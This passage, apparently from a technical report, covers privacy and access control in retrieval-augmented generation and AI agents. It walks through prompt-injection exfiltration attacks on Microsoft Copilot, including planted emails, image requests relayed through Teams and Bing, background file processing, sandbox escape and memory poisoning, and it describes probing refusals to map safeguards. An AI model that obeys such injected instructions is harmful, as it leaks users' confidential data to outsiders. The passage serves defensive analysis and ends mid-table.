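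Homomorphic encryption scales poorly for retrieval, according to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), although the method looks best in the table.

Simpler ways of disguising the vectors protect them poorly. Morris and colleagues found a level of random noise that reduced the main measure of reconstruction quality to 13% of its earlier value while lowering search quality by only about 2%, though ten times as much noise made the search useless. However, their attack had not been trained on noisy vectors, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise first. Another proposal is to multiply every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length one.

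### Building permissions into the vectors

Some recent designs, called geometric access control, use a secret transformation both to disguise the vectors and to enforce permissions. A trusted server holds a separate key for each policy, which is a set of documents with the same access rules. The project plan and the salary review would have different keys. The server transforms each embedding with its policy's key before storing it, and transforms a user's question with the key of a policy that the user may search.

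The simplest transformation is a rotation, R_p for policy p. Rotating a question e_q and a passage e in the same way does not change their similarity:

⟨R_p e_q, R_p e⟩ = ⟨e_q, e⟩.

The brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity if both vectors have length one. When Ben searches with the plan's key, passages from the plan keep their usual scores. Passages from the salary review are rotated differently, so they score close to zero, typically within about 0.05 for vectors of 384 numbers.

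A second method gives a firmer guarantee. It adds an anchor to each vector, a block of extra numbers with length M that is identical within a policy and at right angles to every other policy's anchor. After rescaling, the similarities are

same policy: (⟨e_q, e⟩ + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policies: ⟨R_p e_q, R_p′ e⟩ / (1 + M²).

The first numerator is at least M² − 1 and the second is at most 1, so if M² is greater than 2, every passage under Ben's policy ranks above every passage under another policy. But if Ben's policy covers only three passages and the software requests five, forbidden passages will fill the last two places unless the software also requires a minimum score.

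### Separate policies, recoverable content

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested whether these transformations also hide the content. They used published code for three schemes:

- Trans-RAG, which combines a rotation for each policy with noise and a mild distortion
- key-parametrised augmentation, which uses anchors and one rotation shared by all policies
- DCPE, a form of distance-preserving encryption, with a separate key for each policy

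They also tested Trans-RAG and augmentation together.

On 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, an unprotected search returned at least one unauthorised document for every query, and about 86% of the passages it returned were unauthorised. Searches protected by any of the schemes returned none. Search quality hardly changed, except under one setting of the anchor method, which almost destroyed it. The published code uses an anchor of length one billion, intended for a different measure of distance. Under cosine similarity, this makes the differences between scores too small for the computer to represent.

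Nouyep and colleagues then considered two attackers. One is a hosting provider that sees only the transformed vectors. The other is a user who is not allowed to read the target documents but has the provider's help in obtaining some pairs of original and transformed vectors from the target policy. The table gives the range across three embedding models.

| Scheme | Pairs needed to recover original embeddings | Pairs needed to forge a query | Provider's success at sorting vectors by policy (1 is perfect) |
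|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |
| Key-parametrised augmentation | 200–300 | 200–300 | 1.00 |
| DCPE | 300–400 | 500–1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG with augmentation | 200–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |

Recovery counts as successful here if the recovered embeddings produce at least 80% of the correct top-ten search results. The attacker needs so few pairs because a rotation is a linear transformation. For vectors of *d* numbers, each pair gives *d* equations, so about *d* pairs determine the rotation. Even fewer give a good approximation, because real embeddings vary mainly in a few hundred directions. Noise made the recovered embeddings less accurate but did not greatly increase the number of pairs needed.

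The shared rotation makes augmentation particularly weak. Ben could learn the rotation from the project plan, which he is allowed to read, and would then need only one pair from the salary review to find the review's anchor.

The study recovered only embeddings, but an attacker could then try to recover the text with the inversion methods described above. It mainly assumes that the attacker has pairs from the target policy, which a provider would not normally have. A former payroll manager who kept a few hundred old passages and obtained a copy of the database might have them, and could use them to attack passages written since. An attacker may not always need pairs, because a secretly rotated embedding is in effect the output of an unknown embedding model, and Jha and colleagues addressed embeddings from unknown models. Neither paper tests whether their method works on secretly rotated embeddings.

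The provider can sort vectors by policy without any pairs. It could see that one restricted group of documents doubled in size this week, but not what the documents contain. A plain reader list in the metadata would reveal the same information, so this is a drawback of the transformations only if a company adopted them to hide its permissions.

Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys periodically and having the trusted server authenticate each transformed query so that the database rejects forged ones. Authentication would not protect vectors that someone has already copied.

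### SAG and its proofs

In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) use ordinary encryption instead. Their system, SAG, encrypts both the text and the embedding of each private chunk before storing them. When Chloe asks a question, SAG checks her identity, decrypts her entire private collection, adds the public documents and runs a normal similarity search on the unencrypted vectors.

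In one version, each chunk has its own independent key. In the other, the chunks form a chain, and decrypting one gives the key to the next. Zhou and colleagues prove three main properties:

- Confidentiality: someone who sees only the stored data cannot tell which of two messages a record encrypts, as long as the standard AES-CBC encryption method is secure.
- Forward security, for the chain: someone who steals the key to one chunk cannot work out the keys to earlier chunks. The stolen key does open every later one.
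- Chain integrity: nobody can feasibly find a different key that passes the system's check.

The integrity proof checks a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the key rather than of the encrypted content. An attacker who altered a private record but left the stored hash unchanged would therefore pass the check.

All three proofs assume that the attacker sees only stored data and that protected hardware keeps the keys and the running computation secret. They would cover a stolen disk or backup, but not an administrator who can read the server's memory during a search, or a prompt injection that makes the assistant send Chloe's decrypted passages elsewhere.

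Zhou and colleagues also report a 0% success rate for each of ten kinds of leakage attack. This was almost inevitable, because the attackers could search only the public documents, and in the inversion attacks the researchers fed encrypted data, which looks random, into software designed for embeddings. The tests show that the encryption was switched on, but they add little to the proofs.

The timings cover only one to ten chunks of 512 characters. Processing ten chunks took about 2.3 seconds with independent keys and 6.4 seconds with the chain, nearly all of it spent on encryption and storage. Decrypting ten took 3 to 6 milliseconds. If decryption time grew in proportion to the number of chunks, 100,000 chunks would take roughly 30 to 60 seconds, and SAG decrypts them before answering questions. The design therefore suits small personal collections. It is awkward for the salary review because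 Ana and Chloe would need either separate encrypted copies or a shared key. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly with a shared index.

### The label an embedding needs

An embedding should carry the same label as its text, as Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 and later attacks further support. A company can't take back a stolen copy, and the thief can try again when better methods appear. That risk outweighs the best argument for a looser label, which is that long passages are still hard to recover exactly.

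Only Ana, Chloe and the software that enforces the label should therefore have access to the salary review's vectors. The same rule applies to backups, caches, test databases and any exports developers make to study search quality. The embedding of a question needs a label too, since Chloe's question about redundancies may be as sensitive as the answer.

Encryption can justify storing the data more widely, because a backup company that holds only properly encrypted vectors learns very little. The restriction then applies to the key, which must carry the salary review's label. Noise, rotations and anchors don't justify wider storage, because someone with enough matching examples can largely undo them.

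## Leaks from assistants that respected file permissions

Accurate labels, early filters and encrypted storage stop people from reading documents without permission. But they don't help when an assistant reads documents for someone who has permission and the contents then reach someone else. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly showed that this could happen with Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

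Suppose an outsider sends Chloe an email containing instructions for her assistant. When Chloe asks whether the project can afford another engineer, the assistant retrieves the project plan, the salary review and the email. She is allowed to read all three, so every permission check passes. If the model follows the instructions, it can write salary figures into its reply in a form that makes her browser send them to the outsider.

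### EchoLeak

The first of these attacks worked in much the same way. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a security company's research team, attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email from outside the organisation. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot retrieved the email when the victim asked an ordinary question on a matching subject. Aim Labs made a match more likely by covering several workplace topics in one long email.

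Microsoft's classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection but missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Ravia argues that such classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are scarce. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them.

The last barrier was Microsoft's list of approved addresses from which the browser could load images. Browsers load images automatically, and an image's address can contain data, so loading an image can send a secret to whoever runs the server. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the browser sent the data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker.

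As Denning's argument about indirect routes predicts, blocking the direct route achieved nothing while the one through Teams stayed open.

Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation made the model use internal data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses the privileges of a more powerful one, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Unlike Hardy's user, who had to know the name of the billing file, the EchoLeak attacker could leave the model to work out which data was sensitive.

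Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In the next two attacks, the untrusted text arrived in a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Varonis found in the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A link to that page could contain a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for phishing links were unlikely to block it. One click made Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and files.

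The data again left through an image. Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's replies only once a reply was complete, but the browser displayed the reply as Copilot wrote it and had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although it scored only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale because the attack required a click. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* explains that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

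CoSnitch, which Varonis disclosed in August 2026, affected the consumer product Copilot Personal but not the enterprise versions, according to Breached.company. It is still relevant here because the data took a similar path. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes a link that made Copilot run an attacker's request as soon as the page opened. This exposed what the victim had shared in chats with Copilot, as well as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them.

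A second part of CoSnitch used a web page with hidden text. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise the page, the text could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's permanent memory. Changing the password did not remove them. According to the United Nations University, the only reliable remedy is to review and reset the memory settings, which most users never do.

Varonis found these flaws largely by talking to Copilot. Whenever it refused a request, the researchers asked why, and its explanations gradually revealed how its safeguards worked.

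### ReLeak

By December 2026 the EchoLeak team was part of Cato Networks, another security company. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and each reached only data that the victim could already read. The attacks used different methods to get the data out.

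One attack used an image and Bing, as SearchLeak had, but needed no click. The fix for the earlier route had evidently left at least one similar route open.

Another leak used files that Copilot created. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), explains that Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers later processed the file in the background and sent the data out. In tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

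The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

Cato's researchers found these weaknesses by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Together with the CoSnitch work, this suggests that companies shouldn't rely on safeguards that fail once attackers understand them.

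Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Faisal also quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### The common path

| Attack | Untrusted source | Data within reach | Way out | Microsoft's fix | Known exploitation |
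|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from any sender | Everything in Copilot's context, including retrieved mail, files and chats | Image request through Teams | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link | Mail, calendar and files open to the victim | Image request through Bing | By June 2026 | Taler does not say |
| CoSnitch | Text in a link, or a web page | Chats and connected Google accounts | Transfer to the attacker's server | 18 August 2026 | Varonis found none |
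| ReLeak, images | Unopened email | Work data open to the victim | Image request through Bing | 15 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |
| ReLeak, files | Unopened email | Work data open to the victim | Link in a saved file, through Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 | Cato knows of none |
| ReLeak, code | Unopened email | Work data open to the victim | Direct transfer from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 | Cato knows of none |

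The companies that found these flaws sell security products and benefit from alarming reports, but Microsoft confirmed the flaws by fixing them. The lack of known exploitation is only mildly reassuring, because a customer would have had little chance of noticing an EchoLeak attack. The attacker could keep the email out of Copilot's list of sources, and the victim's browser contacted only a Microsoft address.

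In all six rows, untrusted text and confidential data are in the same context, and something connected to that context can send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had seen it in a dozen products before EchoLeak.

Removing any one of the three elements stops the leak. But an assistant without private data can't answer Chloe's question, and one that ignores outside text can't summarise a supplier's email. The ways out are easier to restrict, but their number keeps growing as Microsoft adds features. *ReLeak* used two that the earlier attacks had not: saved files and running code. An attacker may also be able to use a way out more than once. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that gave an attacker a live connection to a victim's Copilot chat, so the attacker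 could read each reply before deciding what to ask next.

### Would label rules have blocked the attacks?

Two of the label rules described earlier apply here. A recipient limit allows data to go only to people named in the context's label, which here is {Chloe}, so the assistant may send nothing to the outsider. Once the assistant has read the email, a ban on untrusted influence lets it reply to Chloe in plain text but not load images, save files, run code or store memories.

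The table applies these rules to the published attack paths. This is an analysis, not the result of a test.

| Attack | Recipient limit | Ban on untrusted influence |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Blocks it if the check counts whoever Teams forwards data to | Blocks it |
| SearchLeak | Blocks it if the check counts whoever Bing forwards data to | Blocks it only if text from a link counts as untrusted |
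| CoSnitch, link | Blocks the transfer if the check covers the route | Blocks it only if text from a link counts as untrusted |
| CoSnitch, memory | Does not stop the page from planting instructions | Blocks the planting |
| ReLeak, images | Blocks it if the check counts whoever Bing forwards data to | Blocks it |
| ReLeak, files | Lets Copilot save the file, so the background software needs its own check | Blocks it |
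| ReLeak, code | Probably lets the code run, because the sandbox supposedly has no outside recipients | Blocks it |

The recipient limit depends on knowing where data will end up. Microsoft's list of approved addresses was a crude version of this limit, and it failed because it covered only the first address the data went to. A service that forwards data to any address should have the same label as the public internet. The saved file is harder to deal with because saving it looks safe when only Chloe can open it, and the leak happens minutes later in different software. To prevent the leak, the file's label would have to stay with it and block the background software from contacting outside addresses.

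The ban does better in the table, partly because it is so broad. Most work mailboxes contain outside email, so the ban would often stop Copilot from making Chloe a spreadsheet after it read an outside message. The recipient limit would let Copilot make the spreadsheet and keep it private to her. A reasonable compromise is to block outside images in every reply, which inconveniences users little, and to use the ban for riskier actions such as running code.

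The ban also depends on the software recognising untrusted text. SearchLeak would defeat a system that treats everything in the search box as the user's own words. To prevent this, the software would have to record that the text came from a link and ask the user to confirm it before treating it as a request.

Both rules must also cover more than the tools an agent deliberately calls. In the attacks that used images, Copilot didn't need to call any tool for sending data, because displaying its reply caused the leak. A system that checked only outgoing emails would have missed all of these attacks. The check must also happen before the browser displays any part of the reply, since SearchLeak succeeded against a safeguard that acted a moment too late.

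Ravia suggests the stricter principle that an outside email should not be able to refer to internal data at all. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also rule out useful work. If a supplier emails a quote and asks whether it fits the budget, Chloe may well want the assistant to compare the quote with the budget. The recipient limit allows the comparison and keeps the result from the supplier until Chloe decides to share it.

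### When the label check itself fails

In the February 2026 error, Copilot Chat ignored a label and summarised users' confidential emails despite company policy, but the summaries went to people who could already open those emails. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot could respect every file permission and still give an outsider the files' contents.

Neither rule would have caught the February error, because it involved no forbidden recipient and no untrusted text. The remedy was to fix the code that enforced the policy. The rules also would not catch oversharing, where the label wrongly names Ben as a permitted reader, or the outdated index entries in *ConfusedPilot*.

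The two kinds of failure can make each other worse. A policy that keeps confidential emails from Copilot also keeps them from anyone who takes control of Copilot through prompt injection. If the policy fails, an attack like EchoLeak can reach those emails.

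## Carrying labels through a language model

The label rules that would have blocked the Copilot attacks only work if the software can determine which label belongs on the model's output. In an ordinary program, a tracker can work out a result's label from the labels of everything the result depends on. If a line of code adds two numbers, for example, the sum depends on those numbers and on any condition that decided whether the line ran. A language model has no such lines to inspect, and it calculates each new word from all the text before it, so any passage in the context may have affected any part of the answer.

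The safe rule is to label the output with the join of the labels on everything in the context. Costa and colleagues do this in their basic planner, and include the labels on the tool descriptions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), carrying labels through a model more precisely is an open problem, and for now a system can only assume that every input label applies to the output.

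### Label creep in one conversation

Suppose Chloe asks the assistant three questions in one session:

| Chloe's question | Text added to the context | Readers under the join rule | Readers if tracking were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the next milestone? | Project plan | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe |
| What do engineers earn? | Salary review | Chloe | Ana, Chloe |
| How much notice do I give for holiday? | Handbook | Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

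Even if the third answer comes word for word from the handbook, the salary figures are still in the context, so the assistant can't post that answer where Ben or Ana would see it. The same applies to every later answer in the session.

For a single call to a model, the join rule is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source programs that insert data into prompt templates and found that only 12% to 14% of the inserted items did not reach the output. The rule is probably less accurate in long conversations, because much of the context is left over from earlier questions.

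Chloe could avoid the problem by asking about salaries in a separate session. An agent can also keep restricted text in variables that its planner doesn't read. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that if Chloe says at the start that an answer is for Ben, the software can retrieve only what Ben may read. Finer tracking is most useful when nobody knows the audience yet, for example when Chloe might later forward an email.

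### Regenerating from fewer documents

Siddiqui and colleagues look for a smaller set of documents that would have been enough, and have the model answer again from those alone. The model first writes an answer y from the full context C. For each less restrictive label L, the software takes C_L, the documents that L allows, and measures how well the model predicts the same answer from them. It accepts L if

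U(y | C) − U(y | C_L) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of perplexity and λ is the loss of quality the developer will tolerate. The model then writes a new answer from C_L, and the system returns only that answer, with the label L.

For Chloe's holiday question, the handbook alone predicts the answer well, so the new answer is open to everyone. Sometimes there is no single best label. If the plan and the review both state the project's budget, either document alone is enough to predict the answer, and the application has to choose between a version for Ben and Chloe and one for Ana and Chloe.

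Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two Llama 2 models. In the first test, each question came with 14 invented personal records, each with a different label, which gave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions. Asking the model which records it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

The second test used pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles. Of 3,465 questions, 647 could have had a less restrictive label. With the smaller model, the method found that label for 57% of the 647, but 23% of the labels it loosened left out a source that the answer needed. When a realistic search engine chose the articles, the method found the less restrictive label in 50% of cases, and 30% of the loosened labels left out a needed source. The third test had 20 agent conversations where a better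 label was possible, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

Leaving out a needed source mostly harms the answer, because the model no longer sees that source when it writes the final version. Computation can also be slow, because the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents if every document has a different label.

### Screening the context first

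In *RTBAS* (2025), Zhong, Chen and colleagues reduce this problem with a screener that predicts which passages are relevant to the agent's next step. The software joins the labels of those passages, then hides from the model every passage that the joined label doesn't cover. If the model requests a tool call that the label forbids, the software asks the user to confirm it.

The screener can be either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 40 labelled test cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

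They then wrote 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks to see how often each method asked for confirmation at the wrong time:

| Method | Needless confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 30% | 0% |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51% |
| Language model as screener | 8% | 11% |
| Attention-based screener | 16% | 11% |

A missed confirmation here generally means the software hid private data that the task needed, such as a card number for a booking. The difference between 8% and 16% is only three of the 37 tasks. The screeners were less accurate at identifying exactly which kinds of private data a tool call used. The language model was right 70% of the time and the attention-based screener 57%, which was no better than assuming that each call used everything.

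In 629 prompt injection tests, RTBAS blocked every attack that broke its policy. It did not track one possible injection because the text containing it had a "trusted" label. When there was no attack, the screeners reduced task completion by 7% to 10%. With the screeners, the agent did worst on tasks in the workplace chat tool Slack, completing only 22% to 33%, because many of those tasks require it to act on untrusted web pages. The agent also took about twice as long.

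### What the choice of documents reveals

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that mistakes in choosing documents can't make their labels unsafe, because the final answer depends only on documents that the label allows. Zhong and colleagues make a similar claim about their screener. Both claims overlook how the software chose the label. In the notation above, the final answer to a question x is

g(x, C_L), where L = h(x, C).

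The model's second attempt, g, sees only the chosen documents, but the selection procedure, h, has read all of them.

Suppose Chloe asks for a note on next year's hiring, and the software sends it to Ben if the label permits. If the salary review contains nothing about hiring, the project plan is enough to reproduce the answer, and Ben gets the note. If the review includes a hiring freeze, the plan is no longer enough, so the software labels the note {Chloe} and doesn't send it to Ben. If Ben knows about this arrangement, he can infer from not receiving the note that the review contains something relevant. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described in 1976.

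A choice among N options can leak at most log₂ N bits. Three documents have eight possible subsets, so choosing among them can leak up to three bits per answer. Siddiqui and colleagues' method chooses among labels instead of arbitrary subsets, which leaves four options for the handbook, plan and review. Ben can distinguish only three outcomes, which limits the leak to about 1.6 bits per answer: an answer from the handbook, an answer that also uses the plan, or no answer. A salary below 128,000, rounded down to the nearest thousand, is seven bits, so five answers could in principle reveal it.

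Ordinary questions would leak much less than this. But the software uses the first answer to choose the documents, so a prompt injection could push the leak towards the limit by making that answer depend on the salary figure.

One solution is to label the choice as well. *SPA* (2026), a system for long-running agents, uses a standard IFC rule that an action inherits the label of any restricted data that determines whether it happens. Here, the rule would label every regenerated answer {Chloe} again, so regeneration would have no benefit.

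Another solution is to choose which documents to use before looking at them. Secure multi-execution, which Siddiqui and colleagues compare with their own method, runs a program once for each security level, using only data allowed at that level. If the assistant always wrote Ben's note from Ben's documents and always sent it, the salary review could not affect what he received. However, the note might tell him to go ahead with a hire that the review rules out.

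Without one of these changes, regeneration stops the model from copying restricted text but provides only explicit secrecy, not noninterference.

### Auditing a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which uses an agent's logs to reconstruct, after the agent has acted, how information moved through the model and the surrounding code. It records where outside text entered, follows it through tool calls and stored memories, and examines each sensitive action, such as sending an email.

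NeuroTaint first checks the action for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for wording shared with the source, and then for similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral. This last step is meant to catch cases where a document changed what the agent did without any of its text appearing in the result.

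Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built for 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the missed flows involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory. A baseline version of Costa and colleagues' FIDES system missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

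The comparison is weaker evidence against strict labels than it appears. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. A working join rule that covered every input would catch every flow within a session, although it would also raise many false alarms.

NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 94% to between 52% and 55% when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. This was partly because stronger models sometimes stopped an attack before the sensitive action, and the test still counted the planned flow as missed.

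A more basic weakness is that NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time. If the salary review and an old email both contain the figure the agent used, removing either one doesn't change the agent's output, and the check could wrongly conclude that neither influenced it. Xu and colleagues prove that this problem affects any test that removes a single copy. Duplicates are less of a problem for regeneration, because it only has to find a set of documents sufficient to produce the answer. If Ben may read the email, the assistant can use it to answer him.

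An audit also comes too late to stop an email from being sent. It can show a company which flows its policy did not cover, but labels can block an action only if they exist before it happens.

### Estimating how much information passed

A label can also record how much of an input reached the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) defines five levels, from no information to full preservation. These levels suit cases like the salary review, where quoting an engineer's pay reveals far more than answering yes or no about a hire.

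Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate the amount mathematically. They make a small random change U to a passage's embeddings inside the model and ask how much the model's next word, Y, reveals about that change. For changes with variance τ, they prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ),

where I(U; Y) is the information that Y carries about U, I on the right is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly changes to the passage shift the probabilities of the next word. The last term becomes negligible as τ approaches zero.

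In their example, a company uses an agent to assess job applications, and an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The estimated flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from the instruction, 27 from the company's hiring criteria and 16 from neutral text. A policy could block the recommendation because untrusted text had the most influence.

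Štorek and colleagues report that the method caught almost all the harmful flows in three sets of agent tests. When it selected the passages for a small language model to judge, the two together were at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 reading the whole record, and cost less than an eightieth as much.

The bits measure how much the output reveals about a tiny artificial change, not about the secret itself. So a company can't set a limit of one bit and conclude that Ben will learn at most one bit about a salary.

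The estimate can also be close to zero when a document decides the answer. If the salary review makes the model almost certain that the answer to Chloe's hiring question is "no", a tiny change to the review won't affect that answer. The measured flow is then negligible, even though a different review might have produced a "yes". Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident, provided its sensitivity to the input stays bounded. High confidence is common, and for one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B, the alternative words had a combined probability below 1%.

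Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, measures how much attention the model gave each input when writing the output. But a model can attend to a passage without using it, and they prove that even a passage given little attention can determine an answer. Because attention alone is not enough, they trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which inputs the model had used.

To control the number of misses, they take one true flow from each of n groups of related code repositories and rank the flows by the classifier's score. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, with

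k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

With 999 groups and a permitted miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The software drops the label of any input that scores below it.

On 19,672 new pairs of inputs and outputs, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed the labels from 44% to 66% of unnecessary inputs, depending on the model. Only 12% to 14% of inputs were unnecessary, so it removed labels from roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call.

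### Strict or approximate labels

Researchers disagree about whether to use such estimates in enforcement. One side considers precise tracking through models an unsolved problem and keeps the join rule. For example, *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the labels of all the inputs to a command. On this view, IFC should supplement least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access its task requires. If the assistant in Ben's project channel can't open the salary review, a labelling mistake there can't release it.

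Others think strict labels make agents too hard to use. Štorek and colleagues argue that any word may slightly influence any later one, so a rule against all influence would block useful work. Zhong and colleagues add that people who constantly see confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them, and the strict rule would then protect very little.

Both objections are fair, but average error rates are a poor guide to what happens under attack. Xu and colleagues' 1% figure holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for text that the classifier misjudges. Even without an attacker, small errors add up. If each of 20 answers contains one restricted flow and the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

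1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

It would be safer to treat a label that software has loosened as a declassification, which needs the data owner's authority. Ana, who owns the salary review, might let the assistant loosen labels automatically for messages between employees, where a mistake would be embarrassing but limited. For anything sent outside the company, she could insist on the full join and approve exceptions herself.

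## Checking labels before an agent acts

The full join is the safest label for an agent's output, but with it, an agent that reads one restricted document can share very little for the rest of its run. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, still uses the full join but tries to keep restricted text out of the agent's context. It also checks labels every time the agent asks to use a tool.

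### How FIDES works

Every tool returns its results with labels that show who may read them and whether they are trusted. Different parts of a result can have different labels. For example, a mail server can verify a sender's address, so the address may be trusted while the body of the email is not.

The software also keeps a running label for the context, meaning everything the planner has read so far. This label starts as trusted and open to everyone, because FIDES assumes that the user's request is trusted and public. If the context has label *C* and a new result has label *R*, adding the result would change the context's label to *C* ⊕ *R*. FIDES adds the result only if the label stays the same:

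*C* ⊕ *R* = *C*.

Otherwise, it stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still use the text without reading it, for example by having the email tool send the contents of variable 3 to Ben.

Some tasks require a model to read the text. The planner can ask an isolated model to summarise a variable or answer a question about it. This model has no tools, so it can't act on instructions hidden in the text. Its answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels on the context and on every variable the model read. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the text then enters the context and tightens the context's label for the rest of the run.

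Before running a tool call, the software replaces the variable names with their contents and compares the labels with the policy for that tool. No language model takes part in this check. A prompt injection might change what the planner asks for, but it can't change the labels or the policy.

### Two rules for tool calls

The first rule covers outgoing messages. Every recipient must have permission to read the content:

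recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the content.

The second rule covers consequential actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. Untrusted data must not influence the decision to take them. The two rules apply to tool calls the same recipient limit and ban on untrusted influence that would have blocked most of the Copilot attacks.

| Policy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
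|---|---|---|
| Recipient rule alone | Sending data to people who may not read it | A hidden instruction makes the agent delete a file or send Ben a misleading message |
| Trusted-action rule alone | Actions prompted by untrusted text | The agent sends Ben salary figures by mistake |
| Either rule is enough | Forbidden disclosures prompted by untrusted text | The same mistake, or a misleading message to someone who may read its contents |
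| Both rules required | Forbidden disclosures and actions prompted by untrusted text | The software blocks more legitimate requests |

Allowing an action that satisfies either rule gives a form of robust declassification, in which data may reach new readers only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision to release it. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure made in a trusted context is probably intentional. In their tests, sending an email had to satisfy at least one of the two rules. Payments and deletions had to satisfy the trusted-action rule, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both rules.

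The assumption about intent is weak because the model, not the user, chooses what to send. If Chloe asks the agent to email Ben about the budget and the agent mistakenly includes his colleagues' pay, the either-rule policy lets the email through because the project plan and the salary review both come from trusted sources.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, describes a similar mistake. Priya emails Alex confidential sales figures. Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, emails Alex to ask about them. An agent answering Alex's mail reads both messages, so only Alex is allowed to read its reply, and the recipient rule stops it from sending the figures to Marco. But the article's sample policy for a chat tool allows any message written in a trusted context. If the software had labelled both emails as trusted, a policy like that would have released the figures.

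The company would be safer if it required the recipient rule for anything drawn from the salary review and had Ana approve exceptions.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Chloe asks the agent to summarise the project plan and email the summary to Ben. The agent's search also returns an email from an outsider, which contains a hidden instruction to send the salary review to the outsider's address.

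| Step | What the software does | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe makes her request | Adds it to the context | Trusted; everyone |
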